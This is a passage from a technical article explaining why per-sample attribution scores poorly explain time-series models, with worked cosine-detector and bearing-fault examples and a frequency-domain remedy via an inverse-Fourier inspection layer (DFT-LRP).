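# Why per-sample importance scores fail to explain time-series models

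## Attribution scores and sampled signals

Feature attribution techniques explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input. If a network labels a photograph "fire engine", for example, the scores show how much each part of the image contributed to that label. Developers use the scores to check whether a model relies on something sensible, and experts in a field use them to decide how far to trust a particular prediction. Researchers developed most of the well-known techniques on images and text and later applied them to time series such as heart traces, electricity consumption and machine vibration.

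In a time series the part that receives a score is usually one measured value at one instant. Such a value is a *sample*, and a set of scores with one for each sample is a *per-sample attribution*. (In machine learning "sample" often means a whole member of a dataset, for which *example* is the safer word.)

### Sampled signals and their frequencies

A vibration sensor on a machine produces a voltage that varies continuously. The recorder reads this voltage at evenly spaced instants and stores the readings, or samples, as a list of N numbers x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. The number of samples per second is the sampling rate. At a rate of 64,000 hertz (Hz, times per second), neighbouring samples are about 16 millionths of a second apart, and a window of 16,000 samples covers a quarter of a second. Samples can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, here 32,000 Hz.

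The list of samples is one description of the signal. The discrete Fourier transform yields another, in terms of steady oscillations:

Xₖ = Σₙ xₙ · e^(−2πjkn/N), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Here j is the imaginary unit, and the exponential is a compact way to write a cosine and a sine that complete k cycles within the window. The sum measures how well the signal matches that oscillation. Each k is a *frequency bin*, whose frequency is k times the sampling rate divided by N. With 64,000 samples per second and a window of 16,000 samples, the bins are 4 Hz apart. Each Xₖ is a complex number. Its size is the *amplitude*, or how strongly the signal contains the oscillation, and its angle is the *phase*, or where the oscillation is in its cycle at the start of the window. Shifting the whole signal in time, with wraparound at the end of the window, changes only the phases.

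A second formula recovers the samples exactly:

xₙ = (1/N) · Σₖ Xₖ · e^(2πjkn/N)

DSPRelated's *Mathematics DFT* presents this inverse as a sum of the signal's projections onto N sinusoids, similar to rebuilding a point in space from its three coordinates. For example, the transform of the four samples 1, 0, −1, 0 is 0, 2, 0, 2, and the inverse formula turns these back into 1, 0, −1, 0, the values of a cosine with one cycle in the window. The second 2 is redundant because the upper half of the bins mirrors the lower half when the signal is made of real numbers. Without the mirrored bins, the amplitudes and phases for a window of 16,000 samples amount to 16,000 independent numbers, so the transform neither adds nor loses information. It is an invertible change of *basis*, the set of units used to describe the signal.

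### Attributions, reference inputs and completeness

Let f be the model and x its input, with entries xᵢ. The output f(x) is a single number. For a classifier, it is usually the score of one class, such as "outer-ring fault". An attribution is a list φ of the same length as x, in which φᵢ is the contribution to f(x) assigned to xᵢ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents the main methods in a common notation close to this one.

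A contribution needs something to compare with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who blame an event on a cause tacitly imagine the same situation without the cause. For a model the stand-in for "without" is a *reference input* x′, often called a baseline. For photographs they use a black image and for text a list of zeros in place of the numbers that encode the words. Many methods then aim at *completeness*, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the two outputs:

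Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

The same property goes by the names summation-to-delta, efficiency and local accuracy, depending on the method's origin.

Attribution scores depend on the reference input chosen for comparison. Sarpong and Commey use Integrated Gradients to explain the output of the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, each input receives a score of ½. With (1, 0) as the reference, the first input receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second differs from the reference. Both sets of scores are correct and complete, meaning that they sum to the change in the model's output.

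For a vibration signal, the usual reference is a flat line of zeros, roughly what a sensor would record on a machine at rest. This probably does not represent "no information" to a model trained only on running machines. Schlegel and Keim (2021), in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, say that the uninformative value of a time series is hard to define. Researchers testing attributions on time series have tried zero, the mean and the inverted value.

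### Five ways to compute the scores

The cheapest method is gradient times input:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output when only xᵢ changes slightly. Gradient × input multiplies this slope by the input's value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) traces the method to work from 2016 that sought sharper score maps for images. For a linear model, it gives each weight multiplied by its input value, which is how practitioners have long read linear models. For other models, the slope at x can be a poor guide to an input's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z for positive z and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets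 a score of zero, although it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed instead, averages the slope over the whole way from the reference to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the function above, with reference 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope of ½ times the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α runs from 0 to 1, the output moves from f(x′) to f(x), and its rate of change is the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the slope with respect to xᵢ. Integrating each term gives that input's score, so the scores add up to the total change, f(x) − f(x′). In practice, users approximate the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points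 enough for an error within 5%, and they advise users to check that the scores add up to the total change.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through a neural network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output neuron a "relevance" equal to f(x). Each neuron k then hands its relevance Rₖ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied. Neuron i receives the share

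Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the activity of neuron i and wᵢₖ the weight of its connection to k. A neuron adds up the shares that reach it and passes the total on. No relevance appears or vanishes between layers, and the scores at the input sum to f(x). Positive scores count as evidence for the class and negative ones as evidence against it. Bach and colleagues are careful to say that this conservation rule does not by itself make scores meaningful, and they construct a rule that obeys it while giving every input the same sign as the output. A common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that in networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient times input. For a large class of networks, then, the two names stand for the same scores, with the same weakness on flat stretches. (If such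 a network has constant terms, these absorb part of the relevance and the input scores no longer add up exactly.)

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in an image they are "super-pixels", patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. The procedure then makes many variants of the input with random pieces switched off, for instance by greying out patches, and runs the model on each. Finally it fits a linear formula g(z) = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ, in which zᵢ is 1 if piece i is present and 0 if not, by minimising

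Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

over the variants, where f(z) is short for the model's output on the variant z. The factor π(z) gives more weight to variants close to the original. A cap on the number of nonzero weights keeps the result short, and the weights wᵢ are the scores. They need not satisfy completeness. When people apply LIME to a signal, they have to decide what the pieces are, and a piece can be as small as a single sample.

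Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in a set S are present and the rest are replaced by reference values or averages. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

with the sum running over all sets S that leave out i. The formula is easier to grasp as a procedure: bring in the features one at a time in random order, note how far the output jumps when i arrives, and average that jump over all orders. In any one order the jumps add up to the full change in output, so completeness holds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the version called SHAP. They showed that, once one has settled what an absent feature means, only Shapley values combine completeness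 with two further requirements. A missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

For signals, it is hard both to compute attribution scores and to define what it means for a feature to be absent. Exact computation needs 2^N evaluations for N features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. For 16,000 samples, that number has 4,817 digits, so in practice one evaluates a small fraction of the combinations or merges samples into segments. Lundberg and Lee define absence by averaging the output over values the missing features might take given the present ones, but the usual shortcut treats features as independent, which neighbouring samples of a vibration are not.

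Two well-founded methods can disagree even with the same model, input and reference. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with reference (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the whole score of 1 to x₁, the input that limits the output, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Methods also disagree considerably on real tasks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods over four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of the difficulty with scores on signals therefore applies to attribution in general. The difficulty specific to signals comes from the index i, which all five formulas share. It runs over whatever units the user has chosen for the input, and for a network trained on raw recordings the default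 unit is the sample.

### A bearing with a damaged outer ring

Bearing diagnosis is a convenient test case because we already know from the physics what a good explanation should include. A ball bearing supports a rotating shaft. Its inner ring turns with the shaft, its outer ring usually stays still in the housing, and the balls roll between them. If the outer ring has a small crack, each ball strikes the crack as it rolls over, and each strike makes the surrounding metal vibrate briefly at a high frequency.

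Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, write this down as a standard signal model. The strikes form an impulse train, a row of instantaneous kicks of strength a separated by a time T:

u(t) = Σₘ a · δ(t − mT)

One kick produces a decaying oscillation,

h(t) = e^(−t/τ) · cos(2πf₀t)

where f₀ is the frequency at which the structure resonates and τ sets how fast the ringing dies away. The vibration is the convolution of the two, which means that one lays a copy of h at every strike and adds the copies up. A real recording also contains noise.

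The rate of the strikes gives away where the damage is. With b balls of diameter d, a bearing diameter D (strictly, that of the circle through the centres of the balls), a contact angle θ between ball and ring, and a shaft turning fᵣ times a second, the two *characteristic fault frequencies* of the rings are

BPFO = (b/2) · fᵣ · (1 − (d/D) cos θ)

BPFI = (b/2) · fᵣ · (1 + (d/D) cos θ)

The letters stand for "ball passing frequency" of the outer and the inner ring.

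An invented bearing has 8 balls, a ratio d/D of 0.25, a contact angle of zero and a shaft that turns 25 times a second. With these values, the set of balls travels round 9.375 times a second. Balls therefore pass a fixed point on the outer ring 8 × 9.375 = 75 times a second, so BPFO is 75 Hz. The inner ring turns with the shaft, 15.625 turns a second faster than the set of balls, so BPFI is 8 × 15.625 = 125 Hz. The recording has 64,000 samples a second, and the model reads windows of 16,000 samples, or 0.25 seconds. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) uses training data with the same sampling rate, window length and shaft speed, taken from a public collection at Paderborn University. With the crack in the outer ring, a window holds about 19 strikes, some 853 samples apart. If the crack were in the inner ring, the strikes would come every 512 samples.

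To tell the two faults apart, engineers usually extract the outline of the bursts and look for 75 Hz in that, a procedure called envelope analysis. They do this because the peak at 75 Hz is low in the Fourier transform of the recording itself. Convolution in time corresponds to multiplication in frequency, so the strikes appear there as lines 75 Hz apart that are tall only near the resonance f₀. In real machines, the strike rate can differ from the computed value by up to 2%.

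### The complaint

Neural networks trained on raw recordings of this kind often detect faults with high accuracy, and the natural next step is to run an attribution method to see why. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp did this in both of their 2023 papers and found the results of little use. In the vibration-concepts paper, they object that such methods assign importance to the model's raw inputs. For a network that reads vibration samples, the scores show how individual signal values affected the output, and they argue that it is hard to derive a concrete reason for the diagnosis "outer-ring fault" from this. An engineer would accept "bursts recur at the outer-ring rate" as a reason, but not a list of scores for individual samples, even if every score is right.

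As evidence, they show LIME scores for one bearing signal, which they call incomprehensible. In the companion paper, Decker and colleagues plot the output of two methods for a convolutional network that had correctly found a fault, and judge it hardly possible to infer a specific pattern. These are experts' judgements of a few plots, and a plot can look unreadable because of the method, the colours or the model. However, Schlegel and Keim had reached a similar view two years earlier after reviewing published heatmaps for several kinds of time series. They report that such maps are rather hard to interpret, even for experts, and that some methods put high scores right beside irrelevant time points, although one would expect a model to have learned patterns over time. As a remedy, one of the bearing papers scores the frequencies of the signal's outline, and the other uses concept activation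 vectors to test the network's sensitivity to named properties.

A score on a single pixel is as hard to interpret as a score on a single time sample, but people view pixel scores together, as an image. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The high scores clustered on a few spots that looked like lesions, positive around the edge and negative inside, so they concluded that the network attends to the boundary of a lesion. The method scored only pixels, and the people looking at the scores recognized the lesions. Scores on words take less interpretation because readers already know what the words mean. In a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for, the scores showed that the network treated "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer and, mistakenly, "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no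 question. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. It relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which any reader can see have nothing to do with religion.

Even for images, patches cannot explain every prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain it, since the tone belongs to the whole picture. They also observe that users cannot be expected to follow hundreds or thousands of weighted features, so the units of an explanation may have to differ from the model's input features. For text and photographs, they could use words and patches, which people recognise at sight. A vibration recording has no such ready-made units, so anyone explaining a model of it has to choose them.

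## Why a pattern spread over time leaves no readable trace in single samples

If a model can be written on one line, we know in advance what a good explanation of it would be, so we can't blame the network for an unreadable attribution. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) mention a suitable example, a model that classifies the frequency of a single sinusoid. For such a model, it does not matter which minimum of the wave one looks at.

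### A detector for one frequency

Let the model be the squared size of one Fourier coefficient:

f(x) = |Yₖ|², where Yₖ = (1/√N) · Σₙ xₙ · e^(−2πjkn/N)

Apart from the factor 1/√N, Yₖ is the coefficient Xₖ defined earlier. The output measures how strongly the signal oscillates at bin k, and that sentence is a full explanation of the model. Multiplying out the square gives the same model in terms of samples:

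f(x) = (1/N) · Σₙ Σₘ xₙxₘ · cos(2πk(n − m)/N)

Now let the input be a cosine at the detector's own bin, xₙ = A · cos(2πkn/N + β), with amplitude A and phase β, where k lies between 0 and N/2. We want its Integrated Gradients scores, with a flat line of zeros as the reference input. The slope of the output with respect to sample n is

∂f/∂xₙ = (2/N) · Σₘ xₘ · cos(2πk(n − m)/N)

For this input the sum equals (N/2) · xₙ, so the slope is simply xₙ, the sample's own value. On the straight line from the reference to the input, the signal is αx and the slope is αxₙ, which averages ½xₙ as α runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying by the distance from the reference, xₙ, gives the score:

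φₙ = ½xₙ² = (A²/2) · cos²(2πkn/N + β)

A squared cosine averages ½ over whole cycles, so the scores add up to A²N/4. The output is also A²N/4, because |Yₖ| is A√N/2 for this input, and the output on the reference is zero. The scores are therefore complete. Shapley values with absent samples set to zero give the same curve, and gradient times input gives a curve twice as high everywhere.

With N = 1000, A = 1, k = 50 and β = 0, one cycle lasts 20 samples and the output is 250. The highest score is ½, or 0.2% of the total, and occurs at every crest and trough (samples 0, 10, 20 and so on). The score is zero midway between them (samples 5, 15, 25 and so on). The 266 highest scores together make up half of the total. On a plot, the scores form 100 equal humps across the window, so no part stands out.

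In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) found a similar result with a small neural network they wired by hand to separate sinusoids of about 1 Hz from sinusoids of about 4 Hz. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another passes those above. The average of each filter's positive output measures how much got through. Integrated Gradients highlighted time points at regular intervals. Although the researchers had designed the mechanism, they found it unclear from this map how the input led to the output. When they scored frequencies instead, only the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz component stood out.

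### The information lies between samples

In the double sum, the terms with n = m are xₙ²/N, and for the cosine above they add up to 0.5. The other 249.5, or 99.8% of the output, comes from products of two different samples. The single-sample terms are the same for every k, so they carry no information about frequency. A cosine at bin 150 has the same 1,000 values as the cosine at bin 50 in a different order, but the detector outputs zero for it.

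An attribution with one score per sample has to divide each product between the two samples in it. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, approximate a model by a sum of powers and products of its inputs. They argue that the term for an interaction between two features should go only to those two features. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that Integrated Gradients divides a product in proportion to the exponents, so xₙ and xₘ each get half of a term in xₙxₘ. For the detector, this reduces 499,500 pairs to 1,000 scores. Each score is a total over 999 partners, so it no longer shows the distance n − m to each partner, which is the only part of the formula that involves the frequency.

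The loss also shows up when only part of the signal is present. With the rest set to zero, the first 500 samples give an output of 62.5, and so do the last 500, but together they give 250. The scores in each half add up to 125, twice the output of that half alone, and no other set of scores could add up to the right output for both halves and the whole. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for networks that predict by adding up contributions from single features. When such a network has to approximate certain polynomials of correlated features, its contributions must misstate the effect of inserting groups of features. The computed lower bound on the total error grew exponentially with the number of features.

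### Shifting the window and sampling faster

If the recording starts five samples later, the output is still 250, because the shift changes only the phase. But the crests and troughs now fall on samples 5, 15 and 25, so the highest scores and the zeros swap positions.

This swap is correct behaviour. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider a model whose prediction does not change when a heart recording is shifted in time. They argue that a faithful map of important points should shift with the signal, since the same part of the heartbeat is still the important one. Such a map is useful because a doctor can see which part of the beat it covers. The crests of the cosine, however, are interchangeable, so "sample 10 was important" describes little more than when someone started the recorder.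 People who average the maps of many examples to find a general pattern have the same problem, because the average for this detector is a flat line at 0.25 if the starting phases are random.

Raising the sampling rate also shrinks the per-sample scores. Recording the same stretch of signal at twice the rate gives N = 2000, with the cosine still at bin 50. The largest share that any sample can hold, 2/N, then falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, although neither the signal nor the model's decision has changed. In a bearing window of 16,000 samples, it would be 0.0125%. A sharper photograph also has lower scores per pixel, but the patch that shows an object keeps its total, and viewers look at the patch. Each hump of the cosine likewise keeps its 1% of the total at any sampling rate, but one hump out of 100 explains no more than one sample does.

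### A component the model does not use

Real signals contain much that a good model should disregard. Write uₙ for the cosine at bin 50 and add to it an oscillation three times as strong at bin 80, 3vₙ, where vₙ = cos(2π · 80n/N). The detector's output remains exactly 250, since an oscillation at bin 80 contributes nothing to the coefficient at bin 50. The average slope remains ½uₙ. The distance from the reference, however, is now uₙ + 3vₙ, so the scores become

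φₙ = ½uₙ · (uₙ + 3vₙ) = ½uₙ² + (3/2)uₙvₙ

The second term sums to zero over the window, so completeness still holds. But at individual samples this term can reach 1.5, three times the maximum of the informative term. It raises the score of sample 0 from 0.5 to 2.0 and lowers the score of sample 50 from 0.5 to −1.0. About 95% of the variance of the scores around their mean comes from the second term, so the plot mainly shows the effect of an oscillation that has no influence on the output.

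Kechris and colleagues explain that this problem is largely absent from photographs because, when two objects overlap, the one in front blocks the other, so each pixel belongs to only one object. The components of a signal, however, add up, so every sample contains all of them.

The simplest unused component is a constant offset, such as a sensor that reads slightly too low. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates its effect on images of handwritten digits. It compares two networks that make identical predictions, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other taking the same images coded from −1 to 0. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero both gave different maps for the two networks. Integrated Gradients gave the same map for both when the reference was a black image, because that reference shifted with the data.

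The same remedy works for the detector. Using the bin-80 oscillation as the reference removes the unwanted term, and the scores return to ½uₙ². But choosing that reference requires already knowing which part of the signal the model ignores, which is usually what the attribution was meant to show.

### Scores that follow the signal

For any signal at all, the detector's scores have the form φₙ = xₙ · cₙ, with

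cₙ = (|Yₖ|/√N) · cos(2πkn/N + βₖ)

where βₖ is the phase of Yₖ. The factor cₙ swings equally far throughout the window. If the scores are large in one place and small in another, the cause is the size of the signal there. Consider a recording of a damaged bearing and a detector tuned to the pitch at which the metal rings. Its largest scores would lie on the bursts. The scores of a model that measured the spacing between bursts would probably lie there too, and the two models would be hard to tell apart from their maps.

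Gradient times input always has this form, and so does Integrated Gradients with a zero reference. Vielhaben and colleagues note that most rules for layer-wise relevance propagation do too. They trained a network to tell male from female voices using raw recordings. The relevance scores over time were spread rather evenly across the loud part of each recording, and they judged it impossible to derive the network's strategy from these scores.

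Scores of this form also vanish wherever the signal crosses zero, even if the output is very sensitive there. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, show this with a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system with three variables. Its state circles around one of two lobes. Near the centre, where x and y are close to zero, a tiny change determines which lobe comes next, and the network's slopes are steep. Gradient times input nevertheless gave x and y little credit there. Over all the states they examined, signed scores from plain slopes were almost uncorrelated with those from gradient times input and related methods (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02). Higgs and colleagues consider neither set wrong, since slopes and attributions measure different things.

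Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. They prove that such inferences are unsafe in general for methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that are complete and that score each feature by its own function when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. The same inference fails for the cosine detector. Subtracting 1 from every sample puts the crests exactly at zero. The output is unchanged and is as sensitive to the crests as to the troughs, but each crest now scores 0 and each trough scores 1.

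### Two models with the same scores

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that any rich enough class of models contains many pairs that share the same attribution for an input but behave quite differently near it. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough. Someone who has only the scores can therefore do no better than guess which behaviour the model has.

A second model, g(x) = ½ · Σₙ xₙ², measures the total energy of the signal regardless of frequency. For the cosine at bin 50, g outputs 250 and its Integrated Gradients score at each of the 1,000 samples is ½xₙ², both the same as for the detector. If we move the cosine to bin 80, the detector's output drops to zero while g's stays at 250. Both sets of scores at bin 50 are correct and complete, but they don't show whether the model depends on frequency. Part of the ambiguity comes from the signal. A pure cosine contains only one frequency,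 so scores on frequencies would not distinguish the detector from g on this input either.

Conversely, two models that agree on every series that can occur can receive different importance scores. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares two such models, which forecast from two successive values where the second is always a fixed multiple of the first. The models differ only on series that break this rule, but Integrated Gradients gave the first value a score of 0.00 under one and 0.20 under the other.

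### Overlapping windows

A model that monitors a long recording usually reads it in overlapping windows, so the same instant appears in several windows and gets a score in each. With the cosine detector, these scores are all ½xₙ², even though the instant's position changes from window to window.

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, checked whether trained networks behave as well. They took five sets of labelled recordings, two of electricity demand and one each of wine, heart traces and sensor readings. To imitate a sliding window, they placed each recording in a frame of random noise that had four channels and was five-thirds as long as the recording. The recording occupied one channel, at the beginning, middle or end, which gave three versions of every example. They trained three networks on all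 the versions: an LSTM, which reads a series step by step and keeps a memory as it goes, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. Then they scored every point with Integrated Gradients and with two methods that alter the input, feature permutation and feature ablation.

If the scores describe the recording, its points should come in the same order of importance wherever it lies in the frame. Balestra and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The averages for Integrated Gradients were:

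| Recordings | LSTM | TCN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Demand | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Wine | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Italy Power Demand | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two Lead ECG | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Mote Strain | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

For the TCN and the transformer, the other two methods did little better, with values between −0.11 and 0.48. The LSTM had high values, which Balestra and colleagues attribute to scores piling up on the last time steps wherever the recording lies. They also measured the share of top-ranked points that fell inside the recording. For the LSTM on Power Demand with feature permutation, this share was 4% when the recording came first and zero in the other two positions.

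The transformer on the Wine data had the opposite problem. With feature ablation, about 95% of the top-ranked points lay inside the recording, but τ was −0.11, meaning the method ranked the samples within the recording differently each time. This is roughly what one would expect if the network used a pattern spread over the whole recording, although the experiment does not establish that. It also cannot distinguish an unstable method from a network that processes the same recording differently in different positions.

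Several scores for the same instant can be combined. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (2022) does this for forecasting models by adding up the SHAP scores that a value receives in all the windows containing it. A high total marks an instant that affected many forecasts. This method suits sudden events but does not help reveal repeating patterns.

### Reading the period off the ripple

For the pure cosine, the period of the map's regular ripple reveals the signal's frequency. The map has 100 humps, and squaring a cosine doubles its frequency, so the signal's frequency is 50. But that frequency was already visible in the signal, and the energy model g produces the same 100 humps.

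The method fails when the second oscillation is present. Multiplying two cosines produces two others, one at the difference of their frequencies and one at the sum. The strongest ripples in the map are therefore at bins 30 and 130, where neither the signal nor the detector has a component. They are three times as strong as the ripple at bin 100 that the reader needs. A detector tuned to bin 80 would produce the same ripples at 30 and 130, and only its remaining ripple would differ, at bin 160 instead of 100. A constant offset causes a different mistake. If 1 is subtracted from every sample, the strongest ripple is at bin 50, which the reader would halve to get the wrong bin, 25.

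For this detector, a reader can still find the pattern by using the signal along with the scores. Dividing each score by its sample leaves cₙ, a pure cosine at bin 50 whatever else the signal contains, although the division is unstable where the signal is close to zero. *FreqLens* (2026), which proposes frequency scores for forecasting models, says that attributions to time steps "cannot directly identify periodic patterns". The word "directly" is accurate here, because the reader has to divide the scores by the signal and then look for the frequency of the result. That calculation goes beyond reading the map of scores and is close to scoring the frequencies themselves.

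## Rewriting the input so that scores attach to frequencies

An attribution method can score frequencies directly only if the model takes frequencies as inputs. A network trained on raw recordings accepts only samples, but one extra layer in front of it can convert frequencies into samples.

### The inverse transform as a first layer

Let T be an invertible transform, such as the discrete Fourier transform, and T⁻¹ its inverse. The procedure has three steps:

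1. Compute the new description of the signal, z = T(x).
2. Build the model g(z) = f(T⁻¹(z)), which turns z back into samples and passes them to the original network f.
3. Run an attribution method on g at the input z.

Since T⁻¹(T(x)) = x, the network receives the same samples as before and g(z) equals f(x). The network needs no retraining. The only change is that each score now applies to an entry of z instead of a sample.

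*Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) presents the construction in this general form and uses it with nine attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and LIME. Vielhaben and colleagues call the added step a virtual inspection layer. They treat T and T⁻¹ as two consecutive layers that together leave the data unchanged, take the scores between them, and note that such a pair could also be placed deeper in the network. Earlier, *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) connected SHAP to frequencies through "domain mappings", rules that translate a switched-off feature into an altered signal.

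Training a second network on frequencies would also produce frequency scores, but they would explain the second network rather than the original. Vielhaben and colleagues trained one network on voice recordings as time series and another on their frequencies, and the two networks relied on partly different cues.

In the spectrum of a real signal, bin N − k mirrors bin k. If an attribution method changes only one of them, the inverse transform returns complex numbers, which the network cannot process. One solution is to keep only the real part, which gives the two bins equal scores. Another is to list only the bins from 0 to N/2 and let the inverse transform fill in the rest, so that one score covers both bins.

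### A model of two samples

The smallest useful example has two samples and the model f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)². The new coordinates are the mean s = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the half-difference d = (x₁ − x₂)/2. The inverse transform is x₁ = s + d, x₂ = s − d. Substituting gives g(s, d) = 4d², so the output does not depend on the mean.

At x = (5, 1) the output is 16. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives:

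| Unit | Value | Average slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| x₂ | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| s | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Both pairs of scores add up to 16 because completeness depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the path. Only the second pair clearly shows that the model measures a difference.

The slopes in the lower half of the table follow from those in the upper half by the chain rule:

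∂g/∂zₖ = Σₙ ∂f/∂xₙ · ∂xₙ/∂zₖ

Raising s raises both samples, so its slope is 4 + (−4) = 0. Raising d raises x₁ and lowers x₂, so its slope is 4 − (−4) = 8. Scores can't be combined this way because each is a slope multiplied by a coordinate, and the coordinates change too. Applying the transform to the finished scores 20 and −4 gives 8 for the mean and 12 for the half-difference. This wrongly implies that the model uses the mean, and the total is 20 instead of 16.

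Changing the units of an input does not change its attribution. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of a model designed for Fahrenheit and then adjusted to Celsius. The slope per degree is multiplied by 1.8 and the distance from the reference is divided by 1.8, so their product stays the same. Attributions do change when a new coordinate mixes several old ones, as every frequency does. This doesn't contradict the requirement of Sundararajan and colleagues that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions, because the functions f and g take different inputs.

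### Passing relevance back to the frequencies

Vielhaben and colleagues worked out the construction for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and the Fourier transform, and named the result DFT-LRP. Write Yₖ = rₖ · e^(jβₖ) for the coefficient of bin k, with amplitude rₖ, phase βₖ and the same factor 1/√N as in the cosine detector. Relevance has to be a real number, so they split each coefficient into its real part, rₖ cos βₖ, and its imaginary part, rₖ sin βₖ, and treat the parts as separate neurons. For a real signal the inverse transform then reads

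xₙ = (1/√N) · Σₖ [Re Yₖ · cos(2πkn/N) − Im Yₖ · sin(2πkn/N)]

This is an ordinary linear layer with fixed weights, so LRP's rule of proportional shares applies to the relevance φₙ of each sample. The real part of bin k supplied (1/√N) · Re Yₖ · cos(2πkn/N) out of a total of xₙ. Its share of the relevance is therefore that amount times φₙ/xₙ. Adding up the shares from all samples, and doing the same for the imaginary part, gives

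Sₖ,Re = (1/√N) · Re Yₖ · Σₙ (φₙ/xₙ) · cos(2πkn/N)

Sₖ,Im = −(1/√N) · Im Yₖ · Σₙ (φₙ/xₙ) · sin(2πkn/N)

The ratio φₙ/xₙ is the factor cₙ that remains after dividing each per-sample score by its sample. Adding the two parts, with the rule cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = cos(a + b), gives one score per bin:

Sₖ = (rₖ/√N) · Σₙ cₙ · cos(2πkn/N + βₖ)

The scores Sₖ have the same total as the per-sample scores φₙ. For a fixed sample n, the terms (rₖ/√N) · cos(2πkn/N + βₖ) sum to xₙ over all bins k, by the inverse transform. Summing Sₖ over all bins therefore gives Σₙ cₙxₙ = Σₙ φₙ.

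The preprint's combined formula has a minus sign in front of the phase and lacks the factor 1/√N. The minus must be a slip, since the preprint's own expressions for the two parts combine to a plus, and the proof that the total is conserved works only with a plus. Kechris and colleagues derive the same formula in an appendix with the plus sign. Their version has an extra factor of 2, which is right only if one drops the mirrored bins and lets each score stand for a pair, and they also lose the 1/√N during the derivation. Anyone who programs the formula should check that the scores add up to the per-sample total.

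Other attribution methods give the same result in this last step. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that, for a linear layer without a constant term, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a reference of zero also reduce to the value times the weight.

### The cosine detector in the new basis

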